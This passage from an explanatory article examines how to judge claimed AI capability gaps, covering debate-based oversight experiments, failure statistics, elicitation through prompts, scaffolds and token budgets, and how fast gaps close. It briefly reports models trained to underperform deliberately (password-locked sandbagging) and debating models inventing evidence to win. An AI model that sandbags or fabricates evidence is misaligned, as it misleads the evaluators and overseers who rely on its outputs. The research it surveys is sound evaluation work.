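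Marro and colleagues found that each model's verdicts matched the human ones 87% to 93% of the time. Even GPT-3.5 reached 93%, so judging a specific claim seems to be much easier than writing a good question. These percentages all correspond to whole numbers out of 61, the number of claims that people decided in the main experiment. The sample is therefore small, and it leaves out every claim on which the models' verdicts were unanimous, including 566 successful challenges to answers. People also didn't check the 1,201 answers that the proposers accepted without a challenge. If all the models shared a misconception, the procedure would not reveal it.

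### Tool gaps have no solution to supply

These filters work for model gaps but not for tool gaps. A real tool gap has no solution within the catalogue, so requiring a solution would discard every real gap and keep only false ones. The request to switch on the living-room lights, for example, would pass only if the catalogue contained a tool that could do it, in which case there would be no gap.

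*Permission Denied* faces the same difficulty with tasks that require something a security rule forbids, which it calls "blocked by design". No run can show that such a task is impossible, so the paper has to argue from the rules. For the six-pair river crossing, the argument is a mathematical proof. Nobody has a comparable proof for a catalogue of 2,375 tools, some with incomplete descriptions, and even human reviewers can only report that they found no way to do the task.

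Testers can still check whether a request makes sense, because that doesn't require a solution. The request about the lights is clear, and anyone in the room could see whether the assistant had carried it out. A request for an appointment on 30 February fails this check whatever tools are available. Such a request would do little harm to the scores in ETOM's Level 5, since declining would still be reasonable. But it would mislead a developer deciding what to build, because no calendar tool could fulfil it. An underspecified request would also distort the scores, because an assistant that sensibly asked for the missing detail would lose a point for not answering "no".

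## Does argument between the models make the verdict more reliable?

When a tool gap is real, there is no solution to run, so the verdict rests largely on argument. Calling the procedure a debate implies that the argument makes the verdict more trustworthy. That idea comes from research on how people might supervise AI systems that know more than they do, and the evidence for it is mixed.

### Debate as proposed in 2018

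*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a way to train AI systems on questions too hard for a person to judge directly. Two models see a question, and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. Only one can win, so they normally argue opposite sides. But both may give the same answer, so neither has to defend a false one.

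The proposal depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. In the paper's example, someone asks where to go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali. Bali sounds better until Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge might not have thought of any of this, but can assess each point once a debater raises it. The debate stays short because good debaters follow a single line of disagreement.

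To analyse this mathematically, Irving and colleagues replace the human with a fast program H. ("Fast" means that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length.) If a model supplies a piece of evidence x about a question q, the program can settle questions of the form

there is an x for which H(q, x) is true.

Whether a large sudoku has a solution is a question of this kind, because H only has to check a completed grid. If an opponent can reply with y, the program can settle harder questions:

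there is an x such that, for every y, H(q, x, y) is true.

Each further turn adds another layer. If the number of turns can grow with the size of the question, perfect debaters can lead H to the right answer on every problem in PSPACE, a very large class that includes perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of moves.

The 2018 theory makes a strong assumption, that the debaters are perfect. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) point out that its honest debater may need an exponential number of computing steps. They designed versions of debate in which the honest debater needs only a polynomial number, even against a dishonest opponent that uses exponentially many.

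The 2018 paper also includes a small experiment in which a classifier that saw six random pixels of a handwritten digit identified it 59.4% of the time. When an honest program and a lying one took turns choosing the pixels, the honest one won 88.9% of the time. Neither could lie about what a pixel looked like. This matters because, as Irving and colleagues note, nobody can usefully debate a coin toss if the coin is never shown.

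### How ETOM's exchange differs

In a debate, both models argue and a separate judge decides. In ETOM, GPT-4.1 both makes the challenge and rules on it, and the proposer never replies. The judge in the last stage sees neither side's arguments, since Dong and colleagues' published prompts give it only the user's request and a list of possible tools. If GPT-4.1 thought of a promising chain of tools and narrowly rejected it, the judge isn't shown that chain, although including it would take almost no extra effort.

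A failure to respond is also weaker evidence in ETOM than in a debate. Irving and colleagues describe an informal game in which two people argue about whether a photograph hidden from the judge shows a cat or a dog, and each may reveal one pixel. If Alice says that a certain pixel is green and Bob doesn't reveal it, he has effectively conceded the point, because he can see the photograph and could win by exposing a lie. In ETOM, the solver, GPT-4.1, sees only some of the catalogue's group labels, so it may name no tool because none of those labels pointed to the right one, even though the gap isn't real.

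In the formulas above, a task is covered if some chain of tools x has no sound objection y, and it is a gap if every chain has one. A debate normally examines one chain, and that chain's failure is good evidence about the others only if the solver chose the best one available.

### Tests with weak judges

Most experiments since 2018 have used language models as judges, generally ones weaker than the debaters. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) compared debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer and the judge questions it. Debate gave more accurate verdicts on all nine tasks. But the consultant had to argue for the wrong answer half the time, which makes consultancy easy to beat. Judges did better with debate than alone when the debaters could quote from an article the judges couldn't see, but the results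 were mixed when the debaters had no extra information.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) uses a fairer version of consultancy, in which a strong model solves a problem and then defends its own solution. In the debate version, a second copy of the strong model, the critic, reads the solution and says whether it agrees. Both then speak in two further rounds, and a weaker model judges whether the solution is correct. The problems are 976 programming tasks and 120 visual logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2.

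The judges' score is macro-F1, the average of one F1 score for identifying correct solutions and another for identifying wrong ones. Each F1 score is 2PR/(P + R). For wrong solutions, P is the share of solutions the judge calls wrong that are actually wrong, and R is the share of wrong solutions that it catches. If 60.8% of the solutions are correct and a judge accepts every solution, its accuracy is 60.8%, but its F1 scores are 0.756 and 0, so its macro-F1 is 0.378.

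Debate raised macro-F1 by 7 to 16 points over consultancy for three of the five debater-judge pairings and made no clear difference for the other two. The 7-point gain came from one pairing under a simpler prompt; the same pairing gained 14 points under the main prompt. Most of the improvement came from judges rejecting wrong solutions they would otherwise have accepted.

Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps only when two conditions hold. The critic must classify solutions better than the judge does without a critic, and the judge must check the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. In the two pairings that didn't benefit, the critic was about as good at classifying solutions as the judge. The judges also checked less when there was a critic. For example, when gpt-oss-20B reached a correct verdict, it had checked the solution for itself 67% to 82% of the time without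 a critic but only 16% to 31% of the time with one. Because there were only five pairings and both conditions failed together, it's hard to tell which matters more.

In June 2026, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, added three pairings on mathematics and reported that debate beat consultancy on five of the eight. Their scores also allow a comparison with a judge that sees only the solution:

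| Task | Debater and judge | Solution alone | With its author's defence | With the critic's opening | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 71.9 | 76.6 | 89.6 | 90.6 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 62.1 | 61.5 | 76.1 | 77.3 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 66.1 | 69.2 | 84.6 | 83.3 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 78.9 | 77.7 | 77.3 | 79.1 |
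| Code | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 72.9 | 74.1 | 75.2 | 73.9 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 64.1 | 53.5 | 70.9 | 69.0 |
| Maths | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 75.0 | 68.2 | 72.7 | 74.6 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 62.5 | 54.1 | 62.5 | 57.5 |

(The scores are macro-F1 multiplied by 100.)

In mathematics with gpt-oss, the judge did just as well with the solution alone as with debate. Its score fell under consultancy, where the solution's author defended it without a critic, and adding the critic only brought the score back up. The result counts as a success because debate beat consultancy by 6.4 points. Debate has a sizeable advantage over the solution alone on four of the eight pairings, all with relatively strong models.

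The last two columns are usually close, so the rounds after the critic's opening add little. A single independent critique gives most of the benefit with fewer model calls.

It's less clear whether the judges use the critic's arguments or just its verdict. In the first version of the study, the judges in the successful pairings nearly always did some checking of their own. But in the June version, the Qwen3.5-35B judge's recall (the share of relevant cases that it labels correctly) was 0.875 when the critic was right but only 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Some of that gap is expected, because critics tend to be wrong about harder problems. Elasky and colleagues still think that much of the judges' behaviour is probably "rubber stamping". If so, the debate mostly passes on a better model's opinion.

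Another researcher, commenting on the June version, objected that macro-F1 is higher for judges that accept about half of the solutions, even if they are guessing. Elasky and colleagues calculated that this could explain only about 1 of the 14 points gained by the larger Qwen pairing on code. On plain accuracy, the five successful pairings gained 2.5 to 10.9 points. The commenter also said that the set-up was closer to a grader with extra steps than to a debate, since the critic is free to agree, and Elasky and colleagues accepted that it isn't adversarial.

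### When both debaters are wrong

An earlier experiment went much worse. In February 2026, Elasky and Nakasako had two copies of GPT-5-mini each write a solution to the same programming task, and GPT-5-nano judged both solutions. In the debate version, the two models answered each other's arguments over two rounds, while in the consultancy version each defended its own solution without contact with the other. The judge could find both solutions right or both wrong.

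When both solutions were wrong, the judge's verdict was right 11% of the time after a debate and 62% of the time after separate defences. Across all rounds in this set-up, the judge accepted 90% of wrong solutions after a debate, 39% after separate defences and 30% when it saw no arguments. Elasky and Nakasako suggest that when a judge sees two confident models answer each other's objections, it concludes that one of them must be right. Both solutions were correct in 82% of the rounds, so the figures for two wrong solutions come from a fairly small part of the data. But debate also did worse than consultancy in 11 of the study's 16 conditions, including some with one solution and a critic. The better results a few months later are probably partly due to stronger models.

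Both models can be wrong about a capability gap, even when the proposer says that no tool can do the task and the solver says that one can, because the solver also has to name the tool and may pick the wrong one. Suppose the task is to deliver the paper letter from earlier, and the catalogue has a letter-posting tool under an unexpected name. The proposer might say that no tool can deliver the letter, and the solver might suggest an email tool. A judge who correctly rejects the email tool and declares the proposer the winner would then record a false gap.

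Two models can also argue about a faulty task, such as making an appointment on 30 February, for which neither "covered" nor "gap" is a sensible verdict. The judge therefore needs more than two options. If the judge rejects the solver's chain, the claim should normally stay unresolved until someone has searched further.

### What each side can show the judge

None of these experiments tested claims about missing tools, so applying their results to capability gaps is an inference. When a solver names a chain of tools, the judge can look up each tool, see whether it accepts the inputs and follow its output to the next step. A proposer claiming that nothing in the catalogue works cannot offer evidence that is as easy to check. If it shows that ten tools in a catalogue of 2,375 are unsuitable, it still has 2,365 to rule out. Debate should therefore help more with rejecting false gaps than with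 establishing true ones.

The results from Kenton and colleagues give some support to the first half of this. Debate helped most when the debaters could quote from an article that the judge couldn't see, and a program confirmed that the quotations were genuine. A large catalogue is much like that article, because the judge can't read all of it for every request, but software can easily confirm that a tool exists and that the solver has quoted its description accurately. If the description itself is wrong, the judge will accept a chain that fails when run.

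The proposer can still help by attacking the solver's chain. Suppose a solver claims that a weather server can set the living-room temperature to 22°C. The proposer can reply that the server only reports temperatures, and the judge can check this in the tool's description. Such replies would stop an overconfident solver from getting real gaps dismissed, but ETOM has no step for them. The finding that later rounds add little doesn't count against these replies. A bare claim that nothing works contains nothing to examine, so the solver's chain corresponds to the solution in those experiments, and the proposer's reply corresponds to the critic's opening rather than a later round.

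That reply would help only if the proposer were better than the judge at spotting bad chains, and Llama-3-8B, ETOM's proposer, is unlikely to be. A stronger model could give the reply instead, while Llama-3-8B still suggests the tasks.

### Mistakes that the models share

Argument can't correct a mistake that none of the models disputes. If the proposer, solver and judge all overlook the same tool, they will wrongly agree that there is a gap.

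*CoEvo* (Zhang, Wang and Liu, 2026) builds a training method around this problem. A single Qwen model with 8 billion parameters writes diagnostic puzzles and attempts each one several times. For example, it may have to work out that a stuck valve made a coil cold, which lowered the temperature of a building's air supply. When two attempts contain incompatible claims, the model argues both sides in a one-round debate. The challenging side must name a rule and a test that would separate the two claims. An external program containing the rules of the field then runs the test and decides between them. If the program can't separate the claims, neither side gets any reward.

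The debate is good at finding mistakes. Steps on which the attempts disagreed were wrong 42.5% to 46.1% of the time, compared with 7.2% to 10.6% for similar steps on which they agreed. Zhang and colleagues use an external program to settle the disputes, because all the attempts come from the same model and share its blind spots. When they replaced the program with a vote among the attempts, the share of industrial puzzles solved with sound reasoning throughout fell by 13.9 points, from 92.7% to 78.8%. When they used fixed rules instead of the debate to choose the tests, the share fell by 4.8 points.

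Agreed steps may contain more errors in total than disputed ones, despite their lower error rate, because there may be many more of them. Suppose the attempts disagree on a tenth of all steps, and 44% of the disputed steps and 9% of the agreed steps are wrong. In 1,000 steps, there would be 44 errors in disputed steps and 81 that no attempt had challenged.

For a gap claim, running the solver's chain would serve the same purpose as CoEvo's external program. The run can show whether that chain works, but not whether another would. If a claimed gap is false but no one has found a chain that shows this, there is nothing to run and the claim goes untested.

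Using different models should help, because they make somewhat different mistakes. In *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) had pairs of models look for errors in GPT-4's answers. They calculated that always choosing the right verdict when at least one model had it would remove 18% to 77% of the better model's mistakes, with larger reductions when the two models came from different companies.

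Actual debates achieved much less. When Chen and colleagues assigned the models opposite positions, they often did worse than one model working alone. In the worst case, GPT-4o-mini scored 82.2 alone and 24.9 after a debate with DeepSeek-R1. These scores use a version of F1 that gives extra weight to finding every error. Debaters invented evidence and made overconfident claims to win. A cooperative version, in which the models had to quote their evidence exactly and concede good points, did better. Over ten runs with two models of similar ability, it beat the stronger one by 2.1 to 2.6 points, depending on which model was the judge.

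Some of the benefit of mixing models may come from adding a better one. Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues (2026), in *Borrowed Strength, Imported Risk*, tested panels of three models that see each other's answers and revise their own, without a separate judge. They replaced one of three identical models with a different one and compared the new panel with the original. After one exchange, the two remaining models had gained an average of 9.58 points if the replacement was more accurate than they were, but only 0.49 points if it was less accurate. In the five settings where the comparison was possible, the panel's majority answer never beat the replacement's own best accuracy. At least one model often had the right answer when the majority did not, and always choosing that model would have added 4.7 to 23.0 points.

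A search for tools could probably recover more of this lost accuracy, because the models in it don't need to agree. Several different models could each look for a chain without seeing the others' answers, and a tester could run whatever they found. One working chain is enough to reject the gap, even if every other model answers that the task is impossible. This should also use fewer tokens than a discussion. In the panels where the newcomer was more accurate, the initial answers and four rounds of revision together used 41 to 87 times as many tokens as asking the newcomer once.

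## Does repeated failure show that the model lacks the ability?

If one chain of tools completes a task, no necessary tool is missing, and if a model succeeds once, it is false that the model can never do the task. Repeated failure is harder to interpret, even when the task is sound and the agent has the right tools, because a tester can try only a few of the prompts and plans that might work, and only a few attempts at each.

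A success can mislead too, though less easily. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin imagine a program that ignores its input and picks each piece of text at random. With enough attempts it would eventually write a correct proof, but nobody would say it can do mathematics. A single success therefore shows little more than that the pass rate is above zero. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a study from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) count a task as within a model's reach only if the model solves it in at least two of five attempts. This strict standard excludes most flukes, but a model that solves a task one time in five would meet it only 26% of the time.

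### What a run of failures rules out

Suppose a model solves a task with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. The chance that it fails n times in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest pass rate that is still reasonably compatible with n failures, set this chance to 5% and solve for p:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

This is the 95% upper bound. A model with a higher pass rate would fail n times in a row less than 5% of the time.

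| Failures in a row | 95% upper bound on the pass rate | Chance that a model with a 2% pass rate would have succeeded at least once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 2% |
| 5 | 45% | 10% |
| 10 | 26% | 18% |
| 64 | 4.6% | 73% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 87% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 99.8% |

A single failure rules out almost nothing, and even ten failures in ten attempts are compatible with a model that succeeds a quarter of the time. If a model fails all n attempts and n is large, the 95% upper bound on its success rate is close to 3/n. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) uses this approximation to treat a task as effectively impossible for a model after 128 failures without a success, which gives a bound of about 2.3%.

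Whether 2.3% is close enough to zero depends on how much work it takes to check the answers. If a program can check them, a developer can run a hundred attempts at a task with a 2% pass rate and usually get at least one correct answer, but the same pass rate is nearly useless if a person has to read every answer.

When a solver attempts many tasks, it is also likely to fail some of them repeatedly by chance. Suppose it has a 25% pass rate on each of 100 tasks and attempts each one ten times. It will fail all ten attempts on five or six tasks, and a program that records consistent failures will list these as gaps. Ten more attempts at each listed task would remove nearly all of them from the list.

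An average pass rate doesn't show which tasks a model never solves, and those are the candidates for a capability gap. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) therefore reports a ceiling, the share of tasks that a model solves at least once, and a floor, the share it solves every time. For example, a model might attempt ten tasks four times each and solve nine of them at least once but none every time. Its ceiling would be 90% and its floor 0%. It would be unreliable on nine tasks and have a possible capability gap on the tenth. However, a model with a 20% pass rate on a task would fail all four attempts 41% of the time, so the true ceiling may be higher.

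These calculations apply only to the prompt and set-up that the tester used. The agents that Hallinan and colleagues tested could have failed a thousand times with the poor tool descriptions, which would put the upper bound on their success rate at about 0.3%, and still succeeded with better descriptions. The attempts also may not be independent. If the software always picks the model's most likely next word, a hundred attempts provide little more information than one.

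### Prompts and scaffolds

Better elicitation means varying the set-up as well as repeating the attempt, and the prompt is the easiest part to vary. In *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models*, Shah and Chaudhari (2025) tried five prompting methods with six models on seven benchmarks. Scores rose by 6% on average compared with the benchmarks' standard prompts, and the ranking of the models changed on five of the seven benchmarks. Asking the model to reason step by step gave the most improvement for the resources it used.

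The same advice can make a weak model perform worse. *LEVANTE-bench* (2026), which compares models with children on cognitive tasks, found that step-by-step instructions cut vocabulary scores by 23.5 percentage points for models with fewer than two billion parameters. These models used up their tokens on reasoning and never produced a readable answer. A tester who tried only the recommended prompt would record failures that a plainer prompt avoids.

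A scaffold is the software around a model that controls when the model is called, what input it gets and how it uses tools. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, compared three scaffolds with five models on GAIA, a benchmark of tasks for general assistants, such as finding facts online and reading files. One scaffold was a plain ReAct loop, another had a planner, an actor and a rater, and the third wrote a complete plan before acting. The accuracy of Claude Opus 4.7 differed between its best and worst scaffold by 28 points on the harder tasks, but by only 3 points on the easier ones. Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffolds, but the results didn't support this.

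The 28-point difference is a generous estimate because it leaves out runs that a software fault spoiled. Counting those runs as failures halves it. The ReAct agent also had a web browser, while the others had a search tool and a text editor, so the tools may explain part of the difference. For GPT-5.5, the difference was only 4 to 6 points.

Starace also cites an older and larger effect, in which Claude Sonnet 3.5 solved 33% of SWE-bench Verified with light elicitation and 62.2% with heavy elicitation. So at least 44% of the tasks it failed with light elicitation must have been within its ability.

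There is good evidence on the other side. METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, reports a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long skilled humans take, that the model completes half the time. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) found no clear difference between METR's general scaffolds and the specialised ones that Anthropic and OpenAI build for their own models. When METR resampled its results, Claude Code beat a simple ReAct loop 50.7% of the time. Raising Claude Opus 4.5's token budget in Claude Code from 8 million to 32 million hardly changed its time horizon.

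A competent simple scaffold may therefore bring out most of what a model can do, at least on software tasks. But two scaffolds with the same average score can solve different tasks. METR found some tasks on which the specialised scaffolds did much worse than its own, in some cases because the scoring code rejected correct answers over stray spaces and line breaks. Someone looking for gaps should count a task as done if any scaffold completes it, so a second scaffold can be worth running even when it doesn't raise the average.

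### Larger budgets

McFadyen and colleagues gave six Anthropic and OpenAI models far more tokens than testers usually allow. The models could also submit as many as 999 answers per attempt, and an attempt counted as a success if any of them was right. These are the average gains from raising the usual token budget to the larger one:

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain in points |
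|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (programming) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The FrontierMath figure is unreliable because the test used only 12 problems, and 11.7 points is fewer than two of them. The small gains on the programming benchmarks are unsurprising, since their usual budgets were already large. HealthBench is more informative because its scores barely changed when its budget grew about 600-fold.

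Some of the benefit came from extra submissions. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting added 25.2 points when the model received automatic feedback on whether each answer was right, and 9.3 points without it. A score that counts any correct submission shows that the model can produce the right answer, but not that it can identify which of its answers is right. Success rates on most of the benchmarks fell when McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last submission. The score that counts any correct submission is the relevant one for a gap finder with an automatic checker, but a score based on a single submission is more useful to a user who has to pick an answer.

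Token limits matter most on long tasks. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that an agent needs more tokens on tasks that would take a skilled person longer, at least in hacking and software work. A fixed limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and a list of capability gaps made under a tight limit will include too many long tasks. For the strongest models on AISI's hacking tasks, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time from about 2 hours to 14.

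One of AISI's tests, a simulated network attack called The Last Ones, would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. A hundred failures at 10 million tokens would have put the upper bound on the success rate at 3%. That would have been badly misleading about the models' ability, though correct for that budget.

Repeated attempts are expensive when each has a large token budget. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, joint work with the security company Irregular, an attempt with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average. A hundred attempts at one task would cost about $1,000, twice the cost of building ETOM, and the resulting bound would still apply to only one prompt and one scaffold. Smaller budgets could miss abilities, because about 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the limit rose from 10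 million to 50 million tokens.

Irregular proposes choosing a budget by cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This cost is high at small budgets, where few attempts succeed, and falls as the budget grows. It rises again once the extra tokens go mostly to attempts that have already gone wrong. A sensible budget is the one with the lowest cost per success. A tester can't calculate this for a task with no successes, and a gap list contains only such tasks, so the tester would have to use the budget from similar tasks that the model does solve.

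### Refusals and fine-tuning

A model can also fail because it refuses the task, as it might with the request to eavesdrop on the next room. Harding and Sharadin argue that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which developers use to make models decline harmful requests, mostly changes how often a model tries and has little effect on its chance of success when it does. Their evidence is that a little more training or a suitable prompt often undoes the refusals.

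If a content filter blocks every harmful output, the model can still produce such output, but the model and filter together can't deliver it. This is a capability gap, which belongs to the whole system, but not a model gap. A tester should therefore record refusals and blocked outputs separately from failed attempts. A model might also underperform deliberately, and those failures would look like any others.

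Fine-tuning, a short period of extra training, can reveal an ability that prompts don't bring out. In 2024, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues trained "password-locked" models to imitate a weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. Fine-tuning on a few good examples often restored the ability without the password. But these models had been deliberately trained to underperform, and an ability that a model fails to use for some other reason may be harder to recover.

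Enough fine-tuning teaches a model something new, so Harding and Sharadin treat the fine-tuned model as a different model. But they count success after very little training as indirect evidence that the original model already had the ability. They suggest that the amount of training needed could measure how hard an ability is to elicit.

### Success after a hint

Suppose today is Saturday 5 December 2026 and someone asks an assistant to book the dentist for the Friday after next, which is 18 December. The assistant can see today's date but keeps choosing 11 December. A tester then adds "List the coming Fridays with their dates before you choose" to the prompt, and the assistant gets it right every time. It may therefore have had the ability all along, despite the repeated failures.

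Harding and Sharadin would say that the assistant can do the task if the hint works for many dates. On their account, a model has a capability, roughly, if it would reliably succeed if it tried. More exactly, there must be some set of background conditions in which, over a range of similar requests, the model succeeds whenever its output is best explained as an attempt at the task. These conditions include the prompt, the scaffold and the settings that control randomness, and the hint is one of them.

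They also offer a test of whether a model is trying. Its output should change when something relevant to the task changes, and stay the same when something irrelevant does. If today becomes 12 December, the assistant's answer should become 25 December. If "dentist" becomes "optician", the date should stay the same. If the hint had been "the answer is 18 December", the assistant would probably still say 18 December after the starting date moved. That would show that it was repeating the hint instead of working out the date, so its original success wouldn't count.

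Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, distinguishes competence, which is what a system knows, from performance, which is what it does when asked to use that knowledge. Babies drop their toys as if they didn't know that things fall. But when psychologists show them a puppet show in which an object floats in mid-air, they stare at it for longer, as if surprised. They seem to know that things fall, but their poor hand control hides it. Other failures come from missing knowledge, as when someone who speaks only English can't follow a sentence in Mandarin.

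On this view, the answer depends on what the hint supplied. Listing the Fridays adds nothing about calendars that the assistant didn't already know, so its earlier mistakes look like failures of performance. If the hint had instead explained what "the Friday after next" means, the tester might have taught the assistant something it lacked. Under Harding and Sharadin's account, the assistant seems to have the ability in both cases, since the explanation also works across many dates and the assistant is plainly trying. That looks too generous when a prompt contains full instructions for the task.

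A tester can make this less a matter of opinion by supplying the result of one step at a time. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), a study of models that process images as well as text, measures success on a step in three conditions: with no help, with the correct results of the earlier steps, and with false ones. In the dentist example, the tester could tell the assistant that the coming Friday is 11 December. If it now books the 18th, it had trouble finding the first Friday. If it still fails, it has trouble counting on from there. The tester could also give a false date. If the assistant is told that the coming Friday is the 10th and books the 17th, it is following the hint without checking it.

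Neither philosophical account makes it easy to prove that an ability is missing. For Harding and Sharadin, a model lacks a capability only if no set of background conditions would let it succeed, and nobody can try them all. They also discuss a harder case, in which, after training, no prompt would make a model attempt a task. It may still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, yet most people would say it had lost the ability. Harding and Sharadin suggest also requiring that the model have a practically available action that would lead to success.

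Much of this doesn't matter to someone who just wants a dentist's appointment. They don't know the hint, so the assistant books the wrong Friday and they miss the appointment. Harding and Sharadin allow for this with a narrower kind of ability, which holds fixed whatever the user can't change. A developer can change more, and adding the hint to the assistant's standing instructions would close the gap for every user without a new model. The two results are compatible if the record states the prompt used for each, since there is a gap with the default instructions and none with the hint added.

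### When failure is good evidence

A failed search is stronger evidence that the model lacks an ability if the search would probably have found a working set-up had one existed. Suppose, for illustration, that a tester thinks there is a 50% chance that some practical set-up would let the model complete a task. If a quick search would find such a set-up only 20% of the time when one exists, its failure should lower the tester's estimate to 44%. If a thorough search would find it 80% of the time, its failure should lower the estimate to 17%. A thorough search that fails is therefore real evidence, though it doesn't prove that every possible prompt would fail.

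Firestone illustrates such a search with Nim Chimpsky, a chimpanzee. Chimpanzees who grow up around people don't learn to speak, but this could be because their vocal tracts can't make the sounds. So researchers taught Nim sign language, and people raised him among human children. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar. Ruling out the most obvious excuse made it safer to conclude that the ability was missing.

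Firestone describes a similar case with image-recognition networks. Nine networks scored at or near chance at judging whether two shapes were the same. On one of these problems, people needed about six examples, while the best network was still near chance after a million. The networks had enough answer options, and the images weren't hard to see. These networks are now old, and the result applies to their design, not to AI in general.

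A more recent case is the mental rotation task in *LEVANTE-bench*, which involves imagining how an object would look after turning. The researchers tried several prompts with six models, including three that other developers had fine-tuned for spatial reasoning. After they corrected for the models' tendency to favour answers in certain positions, none of the prompts reliably beat guessing. The failure persisted across prompts, models and training, so it probably isn't a quirk of any one set-up. But the general-purpose models in this comparison had at most eight billion parameters, so the result doesn't extend to the strongest models.

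A score that stops rising as the budget grows is also evidence of a limit, but only for the kind of help the tester added. On HealthBench, all six models that McFadyen and colleagues tested levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens, yet allowing repeated submissions still raised success by about 14 points. Faulty tasks like those in SWE-Bench Pro can also cause a plateau, because extra tokens don't help when a test rejects correct fixes.

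AISI is working on "minimum informative budgets", which it sets by checking whether a model keeps solving new tasks as compute increases. A gap finder could apply the same rule to elicitation generally, adding prompts, scaffolds and tokens until several rounds in a row close no more of the listed gaps. It would then report the remaining failures and everything it had tried.

### How fast gaps expire

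Even a well-supported gap may close quickly, as scores on the FrontierMath benchmark show. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the best score was 2% before OpenAI announced o3, 24% after that, and 40.7% at the end of 2025. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviewed 18 months of forecasts, including Todd's own forecast of 32% for the end of 2026. The score had reached 94% by September of that year. If the 40.7% and 94% scores cover the same problems, then within nine months a model could solve about nine in ten of the problems that were unsolved at the end of 2025.

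Forecasts aren't always this far off. In the survey that Epoch AI reviewed, the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, which was almost exactly right. But Todd found that most forecasters, from members of the public to AI experts, had expected slower progress than occurred. The failure of today's models is therefore not enough to support a prediction that a gap will last for years.

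Other measures also rose quickly. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) reports that time horizons grew about sixfold in nine months, a doubling roughly every three and a half months. By May 2026, AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded almost every time on the longest tasks in its set of narrow hacking tests, which would take a person up to 12 hours, even with only 2.5 million tokens. With so few failures, the set could no longer show the models' limits.

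Reports of model failures are often out of date by the time they are published. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) examined 40 studies and other records and found that the newest model in each was typically about nine months old at publication. METR's time horizons had grown sixfold over the same period. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) looked at a much larger set of papers and found that, of those available to them in full text, only 18.4% stated when the testing took place. Without that date, a reader can't tell whether a reported gap is likely to have closed.

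*The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* points out that a result doesn't become wrong just because it is old. The finding that GPT-4o failed to change "dog" to "cat" is still true, and is misleading only when someone presents it as a limit of current models.

Retesting should include tasks that earlier models passed, because a newer model can fail them. AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the set of tests, even as average scores rose. A developer who replaces an assistant's model and rechecks only the old list of gaps would miss any new ones.

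## Can a gap be confirmed by removing or supplying a tool?

A tester can learn more about why an assistant fails from an intervention test, in which they change one thing and try again, than from repeated failures alone. If the cause is a missing tool, supplying the tool should end the failure, and removing it should bring the failure back.

For the dentist's appointment, a tester would run the same request several times with a calendar tool and several times without one, keeping the model, prompt and budget the same. The possible results are:

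| | Succeeds with the tool | Fails with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Fails without the tool | The assistant lacked a usable tool | Model gap, faulty task or bad tool |
| Succeeds without the tool | No gap | The tool gets in the way |

Both halves of the test produce pass rates, so each needs enough attempts to rule out luck. Removing a tool takes less work than supplying a missing one, which someone has to build first.

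### Removing the tools that a task depends on

Cheng and colleagues used removal to create their impossible tasks. They started with 2,327 tasks from four tool-use benchmarks, each with a fixed list of tools, and ran GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 on them. They then compared the successful runs. If S₁, S₂ and S₃ are the sets of tools that the three models used on a task, the critical tools are those in all three sets:

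C = S₁ ∩ S₂ ∩ S₃.

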